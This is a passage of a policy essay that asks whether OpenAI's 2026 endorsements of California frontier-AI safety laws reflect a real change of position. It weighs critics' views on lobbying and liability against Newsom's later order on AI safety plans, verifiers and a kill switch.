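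Other technology interests did not change their positions as OpenAI did. The California Chamber of Commerce registered "oppose unless amended" on SB 813, arguing that the seven-member commission then in the bill could not possibly have the expertise to set standards for every industry. The final law gave the task to a state agency instead. A coalition of trade associations led by the Chamber also wanted changes to SB 1119, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Because OpenAI broke with much of its industry, its endorsements are hard to dismiss as a position that every company found convenient.

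### The sceptical reading and OpenAI's case

Critics accept that OpenAI changed its position but doubt that its interests changed. Bordelon writes that the company's lobbyists had substantial input into the California and New York laws, and that the laws Lehane favours are weak regulation and add little new liability for catastrophes. Privacy advocates widely saw the state privacy laws that Lehane took as his model as gifts to the industry, particularly because they stopped people from suing over violations. Gizmodo describes AI companies' state lobbying as an effort to "work the refs".

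The Next Web argues that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on Lehane's federal list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. It notes that OpenAI had said nothing about a proposal from Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions, including the power to suspend an AI company from operating in the state. On this reading, OpenAI's concern is "which state rules, not whether" there are any. Stan makes a similar argument about who writes the rules and adds that OpenAI asked California to toughen a law it had once opposed.

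Some of this is persuasive. OpenAI has not supported any state frontier law that would make it pay damages for a catastrophe. As recently as February it was promoting a bill to limit such payments, and its president's donations to a super PAC help fund a campaign against state AI rules.

The argument about smaller rivals is weaker for frontier safety than for chatbots. The main duties in the three state frontier laws fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Lehane asked Congress to cover only the few laboratories building the most capable systems. SB 1119 does cover smaller companies, and the American Innovators Network complained that it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The Florida proposal is little evidence so far, because the state's attorney general had made it only that week and a company can reasonably oppose criminal penalties while accepting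 fines.

OpenAI replies that it now wants binding rules, and Lehane wrote that the company would support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". He told Bordelon that government oversight gives the public confidence in the technology, which is a commercial as well as a civic reason to want rules.

The best evidence for this is that OpenAI has backed bills its critics wrote or shaped. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project sponsored AB 1864, and the Secure AI Project and Anthropic recommended changes to SB 315. OpenAI therefore can't have made writing the bill a strict condition of its support. But AB 1864 imposes no duties on OpenAI, so SB 315 is the only strong example.

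OpenAI weakened its case slightly later in September, when Brockman signed the White House accord three weeks after Lehane had asked for mandatory rules. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* described the executives at that meeting as endorsing a federal vision that favoured self-regulation over government oversight. The two acts are compatible, because Lehane had already written that industry standards would complement mandatory rules and not replace them, but the accord gave Congress a reason to delay, which OpenAI said it did not want.

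### Which objections survive the reversal

The reversal rules out a fixed objection to state rules as such. A company that thought states should not regulate frontier models would not have endorsed SB 315 while legislators could still reject it, or urged other states to copy it. It would also have had little reason to expand its state policy staff, as OpenAI did in September. Curi reports that the new hires included Jessica Schumer, who had led Amazon's policy work in New York and would oversee policy and partnerships across the Northeast.

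OpenAI still holds a weaker form of its venue objection. It prefers federal rules, wants Congress to displace state frontier laws eventually, and warned in July against "mission creep" by the states. This preference was enough for OpenAI to oppose a state bill in 2024 but not in 2026, perhaps because waiting for Congress no longer looked like a way to avoid state law.

The audits made compliance cost look less important, but there is much less evidence about liability, because none of the frontier laws OpenAI endorsed tests that objection. SB 813 explicitly creates no liability solely for failing to follow its standards, and according to Mondaq's note on auditors, an audit under one of the new laws can help a company reduce its liability for harm.

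A test of the precedent objection came on 18 September, nine days after the endorsements. Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Mondaq reports that he brought forward some deadlines in SB 813 and AB 1405 by about a year and asked an expert group how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The order raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and of a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

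In little more than a week, two mild laws had become the basis for something much closer to SB 1047, which is what a company fears when it objects to a law for the precedent it sets. Newsom leaves office in January, as CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* notes, so his successor will decide how much of the plan to pursue. If OpenAI accepts on-site verifiers and a shutdown requirement from California, concern about precedent probably did not hold it back in 2025. If it answers that such decisions belong to federal experts, the "mission creep" warning will have marked the limit of its support for state rules.
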